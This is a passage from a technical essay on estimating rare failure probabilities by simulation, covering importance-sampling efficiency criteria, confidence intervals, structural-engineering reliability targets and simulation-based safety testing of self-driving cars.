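The relative error of a fitted proposal depends on the random sample used to fit it. Tuffin and Ridder estimated the probability, just under 1 percent, that an exponential variable with mean 1 falls below 0.01. They used the cross-entropy method to fit the rate of an exponential proposal 100 times, with 1,000 runs each. The worst fit had about 8.5 times the variance of the best, but even the worst had less than a twentieth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo. They therefore propose a *probabilistic* bounded relative error,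 which requires that, for any chosen confidence below 100 percent, there is a limit that the fitted proposal's relative error stays below with that confidence.

### When the variance is too strict

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, object that a large variance need not mean a bad estimate. In the earlier example with failure thresholds at 5 and −6, the overlooked tail made the variance enormous but hardly affected the estimate.

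They trace the problem to Chebyshev's inequality. A small variance is enough to make a large error unlikely, but it isn't necessary. Their alternative measures the error directly. For a tolerance $\alpha$, it takes the smallest relative error that the estimate exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\delta_\alpha = \inf\{\delta > 0 : P(|\hat p - p| > \delta p) \le \alpha\}.$$

An estimator is *strongly probabilistically efficient* if $\delta_\alpha$ goes to zero for every $\alpha$, with a number of runs that grows more slowly than any negative power of $p$. It is *weakly probabilistically efficient* if $\delta_\alpha$ stays below some limit under 100 percent. Every logarithmically efficient estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient, but the reverse is not always true.

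To prove the strong property for a proposal that leaves out some failures, Bai and colleagues split the failure region into a main part and a neglected part. The main part's share of the failure probability must tend to 1, and the proposal must be logarithmically efficient for that part. The number of runs times the chance that one run lands in the neglected part must tend to zero. They show that tilting towards the single most likely failure meets these conditions under standard large-deviations assumptions, provided there are finitely many local most-likely failures. If several failures are equally likely and none is more likely, the proposal must mix tilts towards all of them.

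The practical appeal is clearest in their test on a classifier of handwritten digits. The input is random noise on the 784 pixels of an image, and the event is a wrong classification. After a week of computing, they had found 100 local most-likely failure points, but not all of them. Proposal distributions built on between 1 and 41 of these points still gave nearly the same estimates, which agreed with plain Monte Carlo where that was feasible.

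The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. At three of the four noise levels, nominal 95 percent intervals from the one-point proposal contained the reference value only 87 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 95 percent for a mixture of all 100 points. At the fourth, where the event was rarest, the one-point intervals contained it 95 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues also give an interval roughly one and a half times the usual width, which contained the reference value at least about 98 percent of the time.

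The paper that proposes the new criterion also gives an example of its drawback. If a run fails when its value is above 4 or below −4.04, a proposal centred at 4 is strongly probabilistically efficient, because the lower region's share of the failure probability becomes negligible as both thresholds grow in proportion. But at these thresholds the lower region accounts for 46 percent of the failure probability, and a thousand draws from the proposal will almost certainly miss it. Its share falls to 1 percent only when the failure probability is around $10^{-101}$. The weak criterion is looser still, since an estimator that reliably returns half the true probability satisfies it.

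The objection is right when evidence other than the draws, such as a search that finds failure points in order of likelihood or a plain Monte Carlo check, shows that the neglected failures are negligible. Insisting on a small variance then wastes effort on regions that don't matter. Without such evidence, the variance criteria are safer, because a region that would inflate the variance may also hold much of the probability, and the draws look the same whether or not it does. More runs also always help under the variance criteria, whereas under probabilistic efficiency the number of runs must stay moderate, since a large enough sample will eventually include a draw from the neglected region with an enormous weight. Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the older ones.

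### Confidence intervals for plain counts

Plain Monte Carlo avoids weights, and when simulations run quickly it may be the easiest method to defend. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, Bai and Lam (2023) compare confidence intervals for the failure probability $p$ based on a plain failure count. The *exact* (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains every $p$ that gives at least a 2.5 percent chance of a count as high as the observed one and at least a 2.5 percent chance of a count as low. *Wilson's* interval uses the normal approximation but computes the standard deviation from each candidate $p$ instead of from the estimate.

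With a true probability of one in a million and 100,000 repetitions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the truth this often:

| Expected failures | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

When the textbook interval misses the true failure probability, it tends to be too low, which is the more dangerous error. With five expected failures, there is a 12.5 percent chance of seeing two or fewer, in which case the whole interval lies below the true probability. The whole interval lies above it only about 0.5 percent of the time.

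For a single failure in a million runs, the textbook interval goes from a negative number to $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$. Wilson's interval goes from $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$, and the exact interval from $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the stated confidence must be guaranteed, and Wilson's otherwise.

Analysts often keep sampling until they have seen a set number of failures. This changes the distribution of the estimate, so the exact interval needs a different formula. The textbook interval does much better under this rule. When sampling stops at five failures, its coverage is 95.7 percent, while the Wilson interval's coverage drops to 92.5 percent.

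### Practical checks

None of these count-based intervals applies to weighted draws, so importance sampling needs other checks. The *effective sample size* is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where the $w_i$ are the weights of the failing draws. It estimates how many equally weighted draws would be as informative. For 10,000 draws centred at 5 it is about 1,500, and a much lower number would be a sign of weight collapse. The sum should leave out draws that did not fail. In this example some of them have weights millions of times larger than those of the failures, and including them would cut the effective sample size to a handful, although they contribute nothing to the estimate.

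The effective sample size and the largest weight's share of the total can both reveal weight collapse, but neither can reveal a failure region that no draw has reached.

Independent repeats can reveal a badly fitted proposal or a region that only some runs find, as Breitung's repeated runs of subset simulation did. Each repeat has to include the fitting stage, because repeating only the final sample leaves a bad fit in place. Repeats are unlikely to reveal a region that very few runs find, and they can't reveal a mistake they all share, such as a wrong weight formula.

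Trying several different proposals can reveal failure regions that one proposal systematically misses, but not regions that none of them reach. If the estimates disagree by more than their error bars, the lower ones are more likely to be wrong, since missing a region makes an estimate too low. Comparing where the sampled failures lie also helps, because wrong estimates can agree. In the two-sided counterexample, proposals centred at 5 and at −5 give the same wrong total from entirely different failures.

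Another check is to make the event more common and compare the method with plain Monte Carlo, as Bai and colleagues did by adding more noise to their images. With thresholds at 3 and −3, 100,000 plain runs produce about 270 failures, but the estimate from a proposal centred at 3 implies only 135. The comparison would show that the proposal misses the half below −3, but it can't detect a failure region that becomes important only when the event is rarer.

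## What do computed failure probabilities mean in structural engineering?

All the checks described so far compare an estimate with the simulator. Structural engineers can also compare their estimates with records of actual building and bridge collapses.

### Load against strength

A structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Engineers write $g = R - E$, where $R$ is the resistance and $E$ is the effect of the loads. The structure survives if $g$ is positive, and the boundary $g = 0$ is the *limit state*. $R$ and $E$ are both uncertain, because the strength of steel varies from batch to batch and nobody knows how strong the worst wind of the next fifty years will be. The failure probability is $P(g \le 0)$, and $-g$ can serve as the score.

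Köhler (2025), in *Structural Safety Criteria*, a university lecture, gives a very small example. A member has a cross-section of $a$ square millimetres. Its strength per square millimetre has a mean of 1 kilonewton and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the load has a mean of 1 kilonewton and a standard deviation of 0.34. If both follow normal distributions, so does $g$, and

$$p = \Phi(-\beta), \qquad \beta = \frac{a-1}{\sqrt{0.10^2a^2 + 0.34^2}},$$

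where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The number $\beta$ is the *reliability index*. Here it counts the standard deviations between the average of $g$ and failure. An index of 3.8 requires a cross-section of about 2.63 and means a failure probability of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The running example has an index of exactly 5.

Most real inputs are not normally distributed, so engineers replace each independent input $X$ with a standard normal variable $U$ that has the same cumulative probability, $\Phi(U) = F(X)$, where $F$ is the distribution function of $X$ (Vrouwenvelder, 2014). A load at its 99th percentile becomes 2.33, the 99th percentile of the standard normal. In general, $\beta$ is the distance from the origin to the design point, which is the most likely combination of transformed inputs that causes failure. In Köhler's example with an index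 of 3.8, the design point combines a strength 2.3 standard deviations below average with a load 3.0 standard deviations above.

### First- and second-order approximations

The *first-order reliability method*, or FORM, finds the design point and treats the limit state as flat there, which gives $p \approx \Phi(-\beta)$. The *second-order* method, SORM, also uses the curvatures $\kappa_i$ of the limit state at the design point:

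$$p \approx \Phi(-\beta)\prod_i (1+\beta\kappa_i)^{-1/2}.$$

A curvature is negative if the boundary bends towards the origin.

The difference is clear if we add 100 standard normal inputs to the running example and lower the failure threshold from 5 to 5 minus 0.005 times the sum of their squares. The design point is still at distance 5, and each curvature is only −0.01. FORM still gives $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, but the true probability is now $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$, more than 12 times higher. SORM gives $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, 4 percent too high.

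Neither method is accurate if the boundary is irregular or if an important failure region lies far from the design point, and more computation does not reduce the error. In the two-sided example, FORM applied to one design point again gives half the true probability.

Simulation can start from the design point and correct for the shape of the boundary. The benchmark *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) does this with the standard tilt and the design point from FORM. In the example with 100 curved inputs, 10,000 draws from the tilted proposal give a relative error of 2.5 percent. *Line sampling* draws random points, follows a line from each in the direction of the design point until it crosses the limit state, and averages the failure probabilities along the lines. In the same example, 100 lines give an error below 4 percent, although finding each crossing takes several runs.

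### A frame in an earthquake

In an early use of subset simulation, Au and Beck applied it to structures under earthquake loading in *Subset Simulation and its Application to Seismic Risk Based on Dynamic Analysis*. Modelling a random earthquake can require one normally distributed input for every time step of the ground motion, as it does for a six-storey steel frame in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011). Subset simulation does not need a design point, which can be difficult to locate among so many inputs.

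*Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) compares subset simulation with plain Monte Carlo on a two-storey frame. Every run used the same ground motion, so the randomness came from the other inputs. Failure meant that the roof moved by more than 0.022 units. Subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level, roughly 4,000 runs in total, gave a probability of $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$. Plain Monte Carlo with 50,000 runs gave $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$.

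The close agreement was partly luck. The relative error of the subset simulation estimate was 51 percent, three times what independent samples would have given. The Monte Carlo figure, which the paper treats as the true value, is based on 12 failures, and its exact 95 percent interval runs from $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 16,000 runs to match the accuracy of subset simulation here, four times as many as subset simulation used. The ratio would be much larger for a rarer failure.

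### What the codes require

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, set targets for the reliability index. These are the values in *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the British edition of the volume that lays down the basic rules, with the probabilities they imply:

| Consequences of failure | Examples | Index, 1 year | Probability | Index, 50 years | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
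| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4.3 | $8.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 4.7 | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3.8 | $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Low | Farm buildings, greenhouses | 4.2 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3.3 | $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |

A revised Eurocode is now replacing this one. It keeps the same default targets, though each country may choose its own, according to *Reliability-based verification of limit states for geotechnical structures* (van Den Eijnden, Knuuti and colleagues, 2024). BSI published the latest British edition, *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design*, in March 2026, but the first-generation Eurocode generally remains the applicable standard in the United Kingdom until 30 March 2028.

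Designers rarely compute these probabilities. They use safety factors, which code writers can derive from the target index. For normal variables, the 2002 edition sets the design value of the strength $0.8\beta$ standard deviations below its mean and that of the load $0.7\beta$ standard deviations above its mean. Dividing the design load by a standard reference value for that load gives its safety factor. In Köhler's example with $\beta = 3.8$, the design strength is 0.696 and the design load is 1.90, so the member needs a cross-section of 2.74. This is 4 percent more than the full calculation requires and raises the index to almost 4.0.

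### Notional probabilities

A note to the 2002 edition describes the failure probabilities as "only notional values that do not necessarily represent the actual failure rates". The values are intended for calibrating codes and comparing the reliability of structures.

This is partly because the probabilities depend on conventions. According to another note, the drafters used normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity", although extreme value distributions would be more appropriate. Later in his lecture, Köhler gives the load a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for yearly maximum loads, with the same mean and standard deviation. This change alone raises the failure probability of the member with an index of 3.8 from $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{-3}$, a factor of 27. Records of ordinary loads may not be enough to determine which distribution is right so far into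 the tail.

The one-year and 50-year targets are equivalent only if failures in different years are independent. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues point out that soil strength, for instance, stays much the same from year to year, so a foundation that survives its first year is likely to survive later ones. For a 50-year index of 3.8, they recommend one-year indices between 3.9 and 4.5, depending on how much of the uncertainty comes from changing loads. The yearly failure probabilities at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 14.

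Most of the safety factors in the first Eurocodes come from a long building tradition, not from statistics. Experts have also chosen different target probabilities. *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, gives a yearly reliability index of 4.2 for the most common design situation. That corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times the Eurocode's for homes and offices.

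Finally, the calculation leaves out blunders. The codes deal with these through supervision and inspection, and the 2026 edition assumes competent designers and builders, adequate control of the work and proper maintenance. The risk from blunders can easily exceed the calculated failure probability. Suppose one building in 200 had an undetected error that gave it a 10 percent chance of collapse over 50 years. This would add $5 \times 10^{-4}$ to the average failure probability, about seven times the notional $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

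### Computed and observed failures

Many engineers long believed that real structures failed ten or more times as often as the calculations implied, and that human error explained the difference. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, from 1987, attributes most structural failures to errors in planning, design, construction and use. Estimates of the share due to design errors alone ranged from 10 to 60 percent.

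More recent comparisons point the other way. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compared the median failure probability in published calculations with the median observed collapse frequency:

| Type of structure | Computed, per year | Observed, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.7 |
| Dams | $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.1 |
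| Tunnels | $5.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.7 |
| Buildings | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3.2 |
| Wind turbines | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.9 |

In all but the last row, structures collapse less often than calculated. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues report the same tendency when they exclude gross errors, and attribute it to *hidden safety*, which arises because engineers size a whole structure for its most critical part, ignore the strength that steel gains after it yields, and round dimensions up.

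The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the medians hide a wide spread. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, found computed values from $10^{-19}$ to $10^{-1}$ per year in 21 publications, a sample they do not consider representative of the building stock. The two columns also measure different things. A computed failure usually means that one part of the structure exceeds one limit state, whereas an observed collapse involves all or much of the building. The ratio for buildings excludes earthquakes and floods, and with these included, Proske and Schmid estimate it at anywhere from just below 1 to well over 20.

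Observed collapses include those caused by human error, which most calculations leave out. A ratio near 1 may therefore mean that the calculations are right on average only because hidden safety and human error roughly cancel.

The direction of the gap also depends on which computed number one uses. Bridges collapse at about 90 times the Eurocode's yearly target failure probability for structures whose failure would have medium consequences, and buildings at about 2.5 times. This comparison is rough too, since the target applies to a single member of a new structure, and many existing structures are old. But it shows how the older belief and Proske's table can both fit the same collapses.

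Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much human error contributes to collapses today. Proske reports that lack of knowledge caused more than half of bridge collapses before 1900 and almost none now, while the share due to natural hazards has risen from 5 to 30 percent. He considers poor design and quality control minor causes in industrialised countries. Proske and Schmid are more concerned about developing countries, where collapse rates are high and many people blame errors and lack of training. The three publications in their sample that model human failure directly give probabilities from $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8.6 \times 10^{-2}$, a range too wide to show how much human error matters.

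### Ranking designs

A notional probability can still be useful for comparing designs. A wrong assumption affects both designs if they go through the same calculation, so the ranking may be right even when both probabilities are wrong. In Köhler's example, enlarging the cross-section by 10 percent reduces the failure probability by a factor of about 7 with a normally distributed load and 2.4 with a Gumbel-distributed load. The larger member is safer under both assumptions, but how much safer is uncertain.

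This argument works less well for designs that fail for different reasons. Suppose a second member has a steadier load (standard deviation 0.10) but a more variable strength (standard deviation 0.20), and is large enough for an index of 3.6. With normal distributions, the second member is about twice as likely to fail as the first. If both loads follow Gumbel distributions instead, the second member's failure probability barely changes, but the first becomes about 12 times as likely to fail as the second.

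Existing structures raise a similar problem. Köhler notes that many simplifications made at the design stage no longer hold for a corroded structure, which makes its computed reliability hard to compare with the code's target. An engineer who models an old bridge in detail and then applies a target calibrated with simpler models is comparing reliabilities based on different assumptions.

Ranking is also not enough to decide how much to spend on safety. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues describe a risk-based approach that minimises construction cost plus the failure probability times the cost of failure, within limits that protect human life. If a collapse would cost 100 million euros, the expected loss in Köhler's example is about 7,000 euros with a normal load and 190,000 with a Gumbel load. The Eurocode gives no target index for structures in its highest consequence class, where failure would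 be extreme. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues recommend a risk-informed approach for these structures, so the actual size of the probability matters most for them.

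## What have these methods shown about self-driving cars?

Unlike structural engineers, developers of self-driving cars have no long record of failures to check their estimates against, and road testing builds one slowly. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. It calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its own rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same cars.

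The argument is strongest for deaths. Reported crashes are about 170 times as common, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches the human crash rate. The argument also concerned testing before release, and some fleets are already in service. Waymo's robotaxis were open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. He would ask how much the driving adds to the confidence its developers already had. He concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, so there is still a case for simulation.

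### Searching for crashes

Many simulation studies search for crashes without estimating how often they happen. *Adaptive stress testing*, for example, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and at every time step the tester adds an error to where the truck perceives that vehicle to be.

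A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, chooses the errors. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the error's probability density. If a run ends without a crash, the agent receives a penalty, which is larger the further apart the vehicles stayed. The log densities of the errors add up to the log density of the whole sequence, so with a large enough penalty, the agent maximizes its total reward by choosing the most likely sequence that causes a crash.

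The trained agent caused a crash in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, while 2,000 plain runs produced none. The 94.6 percent figure measures how good the agent is at causing crashes, not the probability of a crash under the assumed errors. By the rule of three, the plain runs show only that this probability is probably below 0.15 percent, so it could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Warner and colleagues do not estimate it, although their title includes the words "importance sampling".

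The agent had settled on a single pattern of errors, and that pattern was not especially likely. Likelihood ratios could in principle turn its crashes into an estimate of the crash probability, but the estimate would leave out every other way of crashing, as in the two-sided example. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the least safe 30 percent of its own samples, crashed the truck in only nine of 300 runs, but those crashes were more varied and more probable than the agent's.

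In the base distribution here, each sensor position error is assumed to follow a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance. Warner and colleagues treat this as a specification that a real sensor must meet, not as a model of any particular sensor. They argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe, but that holds only if its errors are also as independent from one step to the next as the model assumes. If errors are independent, the probability of ten successive errors of more than one standard deviation to the left is about one in 100 million. If a sensor's error persists for all ten steps, the probability is about one in six, even with the same spread at every step. This difference could matter a great deal because a leftward bias caused the crashes.

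### Highway traffic learned from video

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated a probability using a simulator that puts one self-driving car among five others on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Neural networks, trained on video of traffic there to imitate human drivers, steer the other five. To represent the variety of drivers, the researchers trained several such networks and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in their last layers. They chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves.

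The event is a *time to collision* below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. Time to collision is the time until impact if the vehicles carried on as they were. It is measured from the centre of the car, so small values usually mean a sideswipe. The probability is the chance of a crash or very near miss in one short drive on this road, with five other vehicles and drivers like those in the videos. The videos show people driving around other people, and they may drive differently around a self-driving car.

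O'Kelly and colleagues fitted the proposal with the cross-entropy method but let its last-layer averages shift by at most 0.01, partly to keep the likelihood ratios under control with about 500 inputs and partly to keep the driving human-like. Under the fitted proposal, other vehicles boxed in the self-driving car, and those behind it drove 20 percent faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo, which is the speed-up they advertise.

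The estimates below are in dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors. One driving program relied mainly on lidar, a laser range sensor, and the other also used camera images. Each of the two middle columns uses 100,000 runs for the lidar program and 50,000 for the camera program.

| Program and threshold | Cross-entropy | Plain, same number of runs | Plain, 1.3 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
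| Lidar, 0.14 s | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Lidar, 0.15 s | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 8.1 ± 0.8 |
| Lidar, 0.19 s | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 | 133 ± 3 |
| Lidar, 0.20 s | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 | 186 ± 4 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | |
| Camera, 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | |
| Camera, 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | |
| Camera, 0.25 s | 45 ± 14 | 68 ± 11 | |

The speed-up looks smaller when the fitting runs are included. For the lidar program, fitting took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000), five times as many as the final estimate. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a relative error of about 37 percent at the 0.14-second threshold, compared with 45 percent for the cross-entropy estimate. For the camera program, fitting took only 20,000 runs, so some speed-up probably remains.

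The cross-entropy estimates also tend to be low. In seven of the eight rows they are clearly below the plain estimate with the same number of runs, and for the camera program at 0.24 seconds the gap is about 2.5 combined standard errors. Rows for the same program share their runs, so these seven results are much weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be. Still, a proposal that neglects some kinds of failure would produce this pattern.

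O'Kelly and colleagues say that their method is most useful when the traffic model is accurate, but that it can still find dangerous situations efficiently when the model is inaccurate. In that case it is only a search method, because its probability estimates are no longer meaningful.

### Neural bridge sampling

Two years later much the same group proposed a method closer to splitting. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard levels of subset simulation with a gradual penalty. If $f(x)$ measures how safe a run is and $\gamma$ is the failure threshold, the $k$-th distribution has a density proportional to

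$$\rho_k(x) = \rho_0(x)\,e^{-\beta_k \max(f(x)-\gamma,\,0)},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the base density. Failures keep their full density, and safe runs lose more of it the further they are from failing. As $\beta_k$ grows, the distribution approaches the perfect proposal. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw samples from the base distribution and run the simulator on each.
2. Raise $\beta$ until the total mass under the curve $\rho_k$ falls by a chosen factor, estimated from the current samples.
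3. Resample in proportion to the new density, then move each sample with a Markov chain that uses the slope of $f$ to head towards failure.
4. Estimate more exactly how much the total mass fell, with the bridge described below.
5. Repeat until a large enough fraction of the samples are failures. The estimate of $p$ is the product of all the mass ratios and this final fraction.

Below 5, each intermediate distribution in the running example is a normal curve shifted towards failure, like the standard tilt. If the mass falls to a tenth of its previous value at each step, the curve's centre moves from 0 to 0.48, then 1.03, then 1.66.

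*Bridge sampling* estimates the ratio of the masses of two neighbouring curves using a third curve between them, here their geometric mean $\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}\rho_k}$. Samples from each neighbour give the ratio of the bridge's mass to that neighbour's mass, and dividing one ratio by the other cancels the bridge's mass. This works well if the neighbours overlap. In the running example, with independent samples, the first step has a relative variance of about 0.12 per sample, whereas a hard level that reduces the mass by the same factor, to a tenth, has 9. In harder problems the neighbours may overlap poorly, so a neural network learns to warp each set of samples into roughly a standard normal shape, which brings the sets closer together. The algorithm corrects for the stretching this causes, so the ratios stay the same.

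Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. These are the typical relative errors over ten repetitions:

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input test function | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Toy car climbing a hill | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
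| Rocket landing, first design | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, first driver | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second driver | $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The only problem resembling a self-driving car is the racing game, which has no other traffic. The base distribution is the game's own track generator, which has 24 random parameters, and a driver fails by scoring below 150 points. The failure probability therefore measures how often the game generates a track on which the driver fails. The results still show that testing drivers by their average score can miss a difference in failure rates. The two drivers average 903 and 899 points, but the first fails about 2.6 times as often. That ratio is rough because the reference values come from 2 million plain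 runs with only about 50 and 19 failures.

The toy car shows that a proof of safety also depends on its assumptions. Other researchers had formally verified that the car's controller succeeds from every starting position in a certain range when the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, and the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs.

### A real car in virtual traffic

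Normal traffic offers very few chances to crash, so it is hard to train a neural network to cause crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, March 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues address this by deleting the uneventful moments from the training data and joining up the rest. This removed 99.8 percent of the time steps in their basic highway test.

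The background vehicles choose among 33 actions every tenth of a second, with probabilities learned from recorded driving. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a notice from a transport centre that helped to fund the work, says that intersections fitted with sensors in Ann Arbor and Detroit supply data for simulations of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. The likelihood ratio of a whole run is a product over all its time steps:

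$$L(x) = \prod_t \frac{P(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the traffic situation, $u_t$ the actions of the background vehicles, $P$ their normal behaviour and $q$ their altered behaviour. To avoid weight collapse, Feng and colleagues alter only the most dangerous vehicle, and only at critical moments, so every other factor in the product is exactly 1. The network has to learn a single number, the probability that this vehicle makes its hostile manoeuvre.

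The training reward comes from the variance of the estimate. Each crash costs $L_q(x)\,L_b(x)$, where $L_q$ is the likelihood ratio under the proposal in training and $L_b$ the ratio under the fixed distribution that generates the training runs. The average cost over those runs is

$$\int_A \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\frac{P(x)}{b(x)}\,b(x)\,dx = \int_A \frac{P(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

the integral in the variance formula for importance sampling. When Feng and colleagues instead generated the training runs from the changing proposal itself, crashes became steadily more common during training, but the resulting estimates of the crash rate were too low, as with the proposal centred at 10 in the running example.

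In the basic test, a simulated car drives 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32 percent of about 3 million runs with the trained traffic, and at a rate of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per run over 234 million runs with normal traffic. Without weights, the trained traffic would have overstated the risk by a factor of about 20,000. With weights, the two methods agreed within their precision on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent at 90 percent confidence took 190 million plain runs or an average of 91,000 weighted ones, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up was 940 times for 25-kilometre drives and 2,370 times for a busy German roundabout.

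Feng and colleagues then put a real Lincoln sedan, driven by the open-source software Autoware, on two empty test tracks. A computer generated the surrounding traffic and fed it to the car as if it were real. Estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on a highway track and 117 at Mcity. Plain testing would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests for the same precision, more than 100,000 times as many.

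The speed-ups from track tests are less certain than those from simulation. Nobody can run 21 million tests on a track, so they can't be compared with the result of ordinary testing. The precision after 117 tests is estimated from 117 weighted results, which may not include the largest weights. Even if the precision is right, the result applies only to traffic that behaves like the model, on the roads tested. Feng and colleagues varied the vehicles and the road layout but not, for instance, the weather.

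### A thousand times the human crash rate

Several of the same researchers have since proposed a safety test, based on this approach, that an outside body could carry out. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for a newer version of Autoware. Part I, mentioned earlier, describes the method.

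Recorded driving contains too few crashes to teach a model how they happen, so the traffic model adds human error. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues then adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the recorded one. The simulated traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data, though the adjustment may have helped produce this match.

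In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, Autoware crashed at an estimated rate of $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ per mile, or once every 330 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate is for driving in daytime and good weather, with a 30 mph speed limit and perfect perception, because the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every other vehicle. It also includes crashes that other drivers caused. For example, Autoware often kept going when it had right of way and a car pushed in front of it.

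This result differs greatly from that of the 2023 track tests. If the figure of 21 million plain tests at Mcity comes from the usual formula, it implies a crash rate of about $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ per test. At the 2026 rate, even a 400-metre test would have a crash probability of about $7 \times 10^{-4}$, which is about 500 times higher. The software version, route and traffic model all differ, so both estimates could be right for their own conditions. But either figure, if quoted as Autoware's crash rate at Mcity without those conditions, would be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the other study.

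A separate part of the assessment tests 14 driving skills, of which Autoware passed six. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, 26 of the 33 test cases ended in a collision. The testers deliberately chose more high-risk cases, so this fraction is not an estimate of how often Autoware would hit such pedestrians in traffic.

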